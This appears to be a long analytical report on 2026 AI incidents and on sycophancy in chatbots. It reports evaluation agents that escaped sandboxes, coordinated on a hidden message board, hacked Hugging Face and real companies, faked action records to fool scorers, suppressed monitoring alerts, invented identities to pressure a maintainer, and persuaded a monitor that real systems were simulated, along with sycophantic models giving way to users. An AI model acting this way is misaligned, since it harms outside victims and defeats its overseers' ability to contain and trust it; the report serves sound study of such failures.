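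One remedy is staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but a small trial can easily miss rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update raised that to 0.10%. In a trial with 10,000 people, the expected number would rise from 7 to 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 150,000 more people. OpenAI's trial in April could not have revealed such a change, because nobody was measuring these signs.

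Nobody knows how much harm this update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. They do not attribute these cases to the update, which was in use for less than a week. One of the deaths followed conversations about suicide that began in March, before the update was released.

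In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders. Levy (2026) describes similar allegations in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* but does not connect them to the April 2025 update.

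### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even minor updates. It also promised to block a release if its testers judged that the model behaved badly, even if there was no other evidence and the user trial looked good. This last promise was the most relevant to what had gone wrong and the hardest for outsiders to check.

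OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy when training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These figures may be too favourable if OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, because the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects.

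In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses to people in distress. It also lists a new evaluation for emotional reliance, which the release process in April had not covered.

That same month, employees again came under pressure to increase use of ChatGPT. Some users had found GPT-5 cold, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done better.

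### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Companies have reduced sycophancy in ordinary use, though unevenly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its model Claude for such guidance. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships, and on that subject Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Companies can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising.

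The results look worse when users keep arguing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had one AI model play a stubborn user who insists on a mistake, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It made a new argument each time, for up to 25 exchanges. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which the tested model ended up asserting the user's false fact or stereotype:

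| Model | False fact, within 5 exchanges | Within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 exchanges | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

(The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which it failed to give the correct fact at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, its own included.)

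Few people argue with a chatbot 25 times, so these rates do not describe everyday use. Still, a five-exchange test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes, although it gave way in a fifth of the longer conversations. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave way, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of these failures.

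Small changes in wording also affect how often models agree with users. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as a name for a cat. Compared with a neutral question, adding "right?" tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less, an apparent improvement. But 103 of the 106 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 percentage points on average. When users said they had settled on a name before asking if it was the better choice, 105 models agreed more often than with the neutral question.

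Parikh could not establish why newer models resist "right?". If companies trained them on requests of that kind, the models would pass a test that always used the same phrase but still give way to other wordings. Parikh therefore recommends testing each release with new wordings. The test costs about a dollar per model.

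## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings that were seen but not connected

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling that something was wrong. In 2026 the company's staff had much more specific warnings that AI agents were getting out of a test environment. The first warning came about six weeks before the agents broke into another company.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find a weakness in a program and use it to break in. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open access to the internet. But many of them exchanged messages through an internal service they all shared. They reached the internet, and then Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown flaws with passwords left exposed online. Between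 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with more safeguards.

### What staff saw and what they decided

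The agents' message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In late May agents used the shared service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident does not identify the team, what it concluded or whom it told.

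On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day a security tool alerted staff to suspicious traffic inside the research network. The responders traced the traffic to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so signs of hacking are normal while it runs. The responders had found where the traffic came from, and they may have taken that as evidence that it was harmless.

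Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders investigating the next day found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, and concluded that somebody or something had taken over the service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' passwords, blocked the flaw they had identified and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuilding also erased the message board. The response leaders did not know about the board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

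The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet by a different route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

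On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which agents were by then also attacking. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

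### How much they could have known

The Therac-25 injured patients at several hospitals, and each hospital thought its accident was the first. OpenAI had a similar problem among its own staff. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, the on-call staff saw the message board in June, and the leaders who approved the repair in July seem to have known about neither.

This explains the restart on 7 July better than it explains the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff had most of the important facts and wrongly judged that the run could continue. Better communication between teams might not have prevented that mistake.

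OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post summarising the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead.

These signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A large company's security staff deal with many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many others they handled in those weeks. Nobody had seen AI agents attack another company on their own initiative, so it would be unfair to criticise the on-call staff for not predicting it.

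But by 27 June there was already a good scientific reason to stop the run, even for someone who thought the agents were harmless. ExploitGym is supposed to measure what each agent can do by itself, and agents that share their discoveries on a message board spoil that measurement. Stopping would have meant losing some computing time and delaying results that were already unreliable.

The restart is also hard to defend. Responders had already confirmed that agents had taken control of a service that helped contain them. They blocked the known flaw and resumed, much as AECL repaired the Therac-25 one fault at a time. OpenAI has not said whether anyone argued for a longer pause, or whether its model-testing schedule influenced the decision.

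### A sandbox that had passed its tests

OpenAI's staff's most important assumption was that the sandbox would contain the agents. Even in its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated". A month later it wrote that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but that the agents had combined flaws nobody knew about. It did not describe the tests. If the tests used only known methods of attack, they could not have revealed these flaws, just as TEPCO's safety assessment could not reveal the danger of a flood.

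A sandbox also faces a harder test when many agents are inside. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. Suppose each agent has the same small chance *p* of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* agents gets out is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

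| Chance that a single agent gets out | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

The chances of a single agent escaping are invented. In the first row, testers who tried 100 agents would almost certainly see no escape and might reasonably call the sandbox safe, but a full run would probably produce one. The message board made each escape matter more, because an agent that found a route could tell the others. A single discovery therefore became a common cause of failure for sandboxes that were supposed to be separate.

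### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI had also assumed that it could run these evaluations without the safeguards it uses for customers. It had a good reason to switch off the filters, which are meant to block hacking. With them on, even a skilled model would score badly, and the company would not learn what protection the model needed.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without changing what an agent does or how well it scores. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Without it, OpenAI relied on the sandbox much as Uber had relied on the driver. Biologists, by contrast, add barriers as their work becomes more dangerous.

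After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and supporting software that its customers' agents use. It found that these ordinary safeguards could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In the table, a drop of that size would cut the chance of an escape among 20,000 agents from 86% to 2%. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it is the only source for the result. If the result holds, the company could have made an escape much less likely with measures it already had.

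### Tasks that nobody could solve

The evaluation was also supposed to contain only tasks that a skilled enough model could solve. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had given some of them far more time to reason than its customers' agents get, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to examine their surroundings and find the message board. They also seem to have had no accepted way to stop and report that a task was broken.

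The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Wijk and colleagues give the creators' estimate as about 30 to 40%, which would be at least 269 tasks. But by OpenAI's count, its models had found correct answers to all but 198, so either the estimate is too high or the models had reached some answers in ways the tasks did not intend. OpenAI's scoring software could not have shown which, because it checked only the answers and not how the agent had found them.

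The agents did not know this. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were looking for the solutions. Either way, the attack could not have improved their scores.

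### The alarm that would have rung

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have caught the first signs of this activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The claim is plausible because the agents were very open in their written reasoning. One agent continued the attack after writing that it was "arguably unauthorized".

The finding is much weaker evidence about the next incident. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and software adjusted with an incident in mind should do well on that incident. OpenAI also did not publish how often the system raises false alarms.

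The system also depends on models continuing to reason openly. Some of the agents in July tried to falsify the records of their actions, though apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

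A page would have given an extra day's notice, but this would have helped only if the people on call had acted on it. An ordinary security tool had already alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

### Six days on site

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

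They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon joined it. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have caught one. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

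OpenAI limited the study's scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May and the detection on 19 July. It also excluded the quality of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that it had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

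*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credited the company for inviting outsiders but objected that it had chosen the investigators and what they saw. The investigators said they had worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone, and that this affected some of their wording but not their main conclusions.

As a result, outsiders have studied the agents' conduct in some detail but not the staff's. Nearly everything the public knows about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI. Nobody has yet questioned OpenAI's managers in public and published their answers, as the commission on the *Challenger* accident did with the managers involved in that launch. Without that, few people would know that engineers had objected the night before the launch.

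### A badly built sandbox or badly behaved agents

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that talk of runaway AI has distracted people from ordinary mistakes. Horatau points out that OpenAI put agents in separate sandboxes but let them all use one internet-connected service, often with the same password. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, so they plan to limit the damage. On this view, OpenAI put software trained to find weaknesses in a weak environment and should not have been surprised.

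Horatau is right about the design. His account also fits the human decisions, which would have been mistakes whatever was inside the sandbox. But one of his examples seems wrong. He blames the early July clean-up for leaving behind material that let agents regain administrator rights on 19 July. OpenAI's timeline suggests that agents stole this material on 13 July, after the clean-up, and that it was still there because nobody had noticed the theft.

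Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* warned against playing down what the models had done, and called the incident the first publicly known attack that AI agents had planned and carried out by themselves. (The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.) The agents' reasoning supports the view that their conduct was part of the problem. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although that agent could not give permission. Others saw the same messages and refused to join.

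These refusals are important evidence that the sandbox's weaknesses alone do not explain the attacks, because those weaknesses were the same for every agent. OpenAI's finding that different instructions and supporting software made attacks far rarer supports the same conclusion. Still, the agents would have done much less harm in a sandbox with no path to the internet.

OpenAI was also partly responsible for the agents' conduct. The company found that in training, models had sometimes received high rewards for getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI did not intend this, but such rewards make similar behaviour more likely, and attempts to probe the surroundings became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. Forlini (2026)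 noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified weakness.

After Chernobyl, the phrase "human error" drew attention to the people who had acted last and away from the designers. "Rogue AI" can do the same. It describes what the agents did on 11 July fairly well, but it leaves out the company that trained them, ran the test without monitoring their reasoning and restarted it on 7 July.

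### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's most relevant remedy puts the burden of proof on showing that an alert is false. When its monitoring software raises one of the most serious kinds of alert, it now pages staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

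On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents copied hundreds of stored passwords and keys and gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems. The first of these steps that OpenAI lists came at 14:43. If the alert had counted as severe and staff had been paged at once, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before that step.

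It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The alert that day was correct, so the rule, read strictly, would have required staff to stop the run. But if they regarded hacking as normal in a hacking test, they could have called the alert false well within half an hour. The rule will work only if "false" means that the activity did not happen, not that someone has thought of an innocent reason for it.

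False alarms could also weaken the rule over time. If 20,000 agents are running and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff receive 20 false alarms. Each takes up to half an hour to check, or up to ten hours in total, and people who have dismissed 19 alarms may not look closely at the next. OpenAI says it is working on tools that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. That would follow Bainbridge's advice to use an automatic response when people cannot react fast enough.

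Other changes address the assumptions behind the incident:

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI now requires software to check the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- **Isolation.** It is adding separate layers of network protection so that one compromised service no longer opens a path to the internet. This is the independence that the IAEA recommended after Fukushima.
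- **Responsibility.** A new procedure is to specify which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.
- **Impossible tasks.** OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

The company also stopped work on the model behind the attack and paused some other training. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new procedure for passing on warnings would have been the most useful change in early July, because it might have brought the May observation to the people deciding whether to restart. The procedure is hard for outsiders to check, as is OpenAI's 2025 promise to take testers' doubts seriously.

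### California's lawsuit

A court may establish more about those decisions. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" the model, although OpenAI had used it only internally. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco.

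It is unclear how hacking laws apply when nobody meant to hack anything. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires a person to break in knowingly. California instead accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which here means endangering the public.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it repay people and organisations for their losses, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Boone reports that Bonta also wants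 the company to give up any profits from the practices.

OpenAI answers that it has investigated openly, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Other organisations did report incidents in their own security tests that year.

Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on whose knowledge counts. The published record does not show that any one person at OpenAI knew by 7 July about the internet access in May, the message board in June and the takeover of the shared service. The company as a whole had all this information. The court had announced no ruling by early December.

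## Security tests with the internet left open, 2026: a wrong setting and an outdated judgement

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents, and soon found that its models had attacked real organisations too. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, so these models had not needed to escape. That same week, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, were acting against strangers through a connection the institute had opened on purpose. All three organisations had switched off the models' hacking filters for these tests.

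### A connection that nobody had checked

Irregular, a security testing company, built the exercises for Anthropic. In each one, a model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine on a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until July. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the mistake.

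The company reported three incidents on 30 July and Anthropic added a fourth in September:

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
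| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company could not reach the third at first.

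Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors, whose disclosures Willison (2026) quotes in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*. In August OpenAI reported that a model had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared its name with a fictional target. Meta said that its model Muse Spark had reached the internet because of a wrong setting by Irregular and had broken into another company. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google knew by July but disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September. It explained that the companies had suffered no harm and that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised a real system.

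Four rival developers had therefore relied on the same supplier to keep their models away from real targets. The published accounts do not show whether the same setting was wrong each time, and Irregular told Axios in July that it was still investigating. Google's reasons for staying silent are weak, because a near miss at one of Irregular's customers was useful information for the others whether or not it hurt anyone.

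The wrong setting also weakened a second safeguard, the model's caution. A model told that it has no internet access has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise, much as the researchers in Beijing who thought their virus was dead had no reason to take precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners to replace "You do not have internet access", which is false if the setting is wrong, with "You should not access the internet", which is still the right instruction in that case.

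### A risk that the institute had accepted

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, one of them new. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and left material for other agents to use.

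Mythos 5 committed 17 of the 19 acts, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models committed none in 44 runs. Some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these rates are only a rough guide to how the models differ.

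In this case, AISI intentionally left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools and work in the same conditions as a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but now admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

This kind of error is harder to find than Irregular's. Someone checking the settings at AISI would have found the connection open, as planned. To discover the problem, they would have had to ask whether the reasons for the plan still held.

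AISI's own research gave it reason to ask. In the spring it had reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and at an increasing rate. On 21 July, four days before the runs began and the same day as OpenAI's announcement, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Four days was a short time to redesign a testing programme, but pausing it would have taken much less. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, as soon as it saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. AISI already knew that its agents had internet access, because it had provided the connection. OpenAI's agents, however, had also broken out of a sandbox, which AISI's agents never tried to do, and AISI says it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people.

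### How a sound decision expires

When people accept a risk, they weigh a hazard of a certain size against a benefit. If the hazard later grows, the decision can become wrong even though nobody has changed the equipment, the rules or the staff.

Suppose a hypothetical institute accepts up to a 1% chance of an incident in each series of tests. The chance is 0.1% when the institute first allows internet access, and doubles every four months as models improve.

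- After 12 months the chance is 0.8%. A yearly review correctly finds it below the limit and renews the permission.
- About six weeks later the chance passes 1%.
- By the next review, after 24 months, it has reached 6.4%.

The institute reviewed the permission on time and judged it correctly, but for nearly eleven months it uses that permission to run tests it would have refused to approve. Reviewing the permission for each new model, rather than once a year, would shorten this period.

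The real risk may not grow so smoothly. If one generation of models can't keep up a convincing deception, no maintainers will be deceived in years of tests, but the next generation may be able to deceive them from the first day. The clean record would then be little evidence of the new model's safety, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were little evidence that a launch in freezing weather would be safe.

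Vaughan's normalization of deviance does not quite describe what happened at AISI. NASA's managers repeatedly saw burned O-rings and accepted them, whereas AISI followed a practice common among evaluators, and its published account mentions no earlier incident of this kind that it had explained away. An organisation can fail to update a judgement simply because it is busy with other things. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" across the field.

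### Two searches and two explanations

After its incidents, Anthropic was at first too confident about how many there were and why they had happened.

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed other runs that also had access, including the fourth incident, and staff found these only in August, while gathering records for METR to review. Anthropic seems to have chosen which runs to search based on its own belief about which tests had internet access, even though a mistaken belief about this had caused the incidents.

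Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, some 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are limited evidence of how well the search works. A method that detects only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

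In October the company disclosed further activity by its agents. Willison quotes a New York Times report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, none of which officials processed.

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September Anthropic considered this too strong, because further experiments on Mythos 5 pointed the other way:

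- Staff reran the model from points in the original record and added evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Separate copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.
- The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

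Anthropic now describes two faults. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Neither fault proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

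In July the company expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model, the newest of those involved, had stopped by itself after recognising a real target. When staff reran that incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic published its first account a week after it began the review and warned that details might change. Waiting for certainty would have delayed a warning that other developers needed. Anthropic also did the work that overturned its own explanation. Still, the error in the first account suited the company, because a setting is easier to correct than the conduct of a model it already supplies to partners. In 1986 the Soviet delegation had made the opposite choice, blaming the operators rather than the reactor.

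In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers tested Mythos 5 on a simulated continuation of the institute's incident. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Once about four had been added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

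Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

### Missing monitoring or bad conduct

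Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the incidents had different immediate causes, but that in all of them the agents "weren't being monitored". "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*.

The timing of Anthropic's four incidents supports him. They went unnoticed for weeks or months, although each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for somebody to step in. The company has since built software that monitors tests live and can block an action, and says the software reliably catches this behaviour.

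Others focus more on what the models did. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had chosen routes their operators had not authorised, which suggests a persistent problem rather than one company's mistake. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that better tests will not be enough, because models in ordinary use have internet access. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is wary of this emphasis because talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Her point explains the hacking better than it explains the invented identities, which nobody had asked for, though AISI had not forbidden them.

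Models behaved differently in similar conditions, and this affected the outcome. Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies, while Opus 4.7 continued. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is a large improvement, but at 30% per run, the chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs is still 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Newer models are not always better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

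In all these simulations, a model that says its surroundings are simulated is correct, so its behaviour may not show what it would do to a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 had also said that real people were simulated.

Anthropic tested new software that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents that the company studied but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The same bad argument therefore defeated both the model's restraint and the check on it. A monitor that looks for traffic to outside addresses is harder to mislead this way, because it does not depend on the model's explanation.

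Martin seems right about the priority for security tests, though Irregular's exercises lacked isolation as well as monitoring. Evaluators test a model partly because they do not yet know how it will behave, so they cannot rely on its good behaviour to keep the test safe. In its later investigation, AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Outside tests, agents often need the internet to do their work, so the models' behaviour matters much more.

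### Strangers as the last barrier

The maintainer whom AISI's agent had targeted refused the malicious code. Another member of the public became suspicious of it, opened it in an isolated environment and warned others. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch these tests, flagged unusual traffic. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

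AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that the margin had sometimes been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 published its malicious software on a public registry, which removed it automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it. The testers could not know beforehand whether the maintainer, the suspicious stranger or the registry would notice the danger, and none of the three had agreed to take part in any test.

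AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, so most evaluations could resume. The institute had also promised to make staff justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This is the most direct remedy for an outdated judgement, because it forces somebody to make the decision again.

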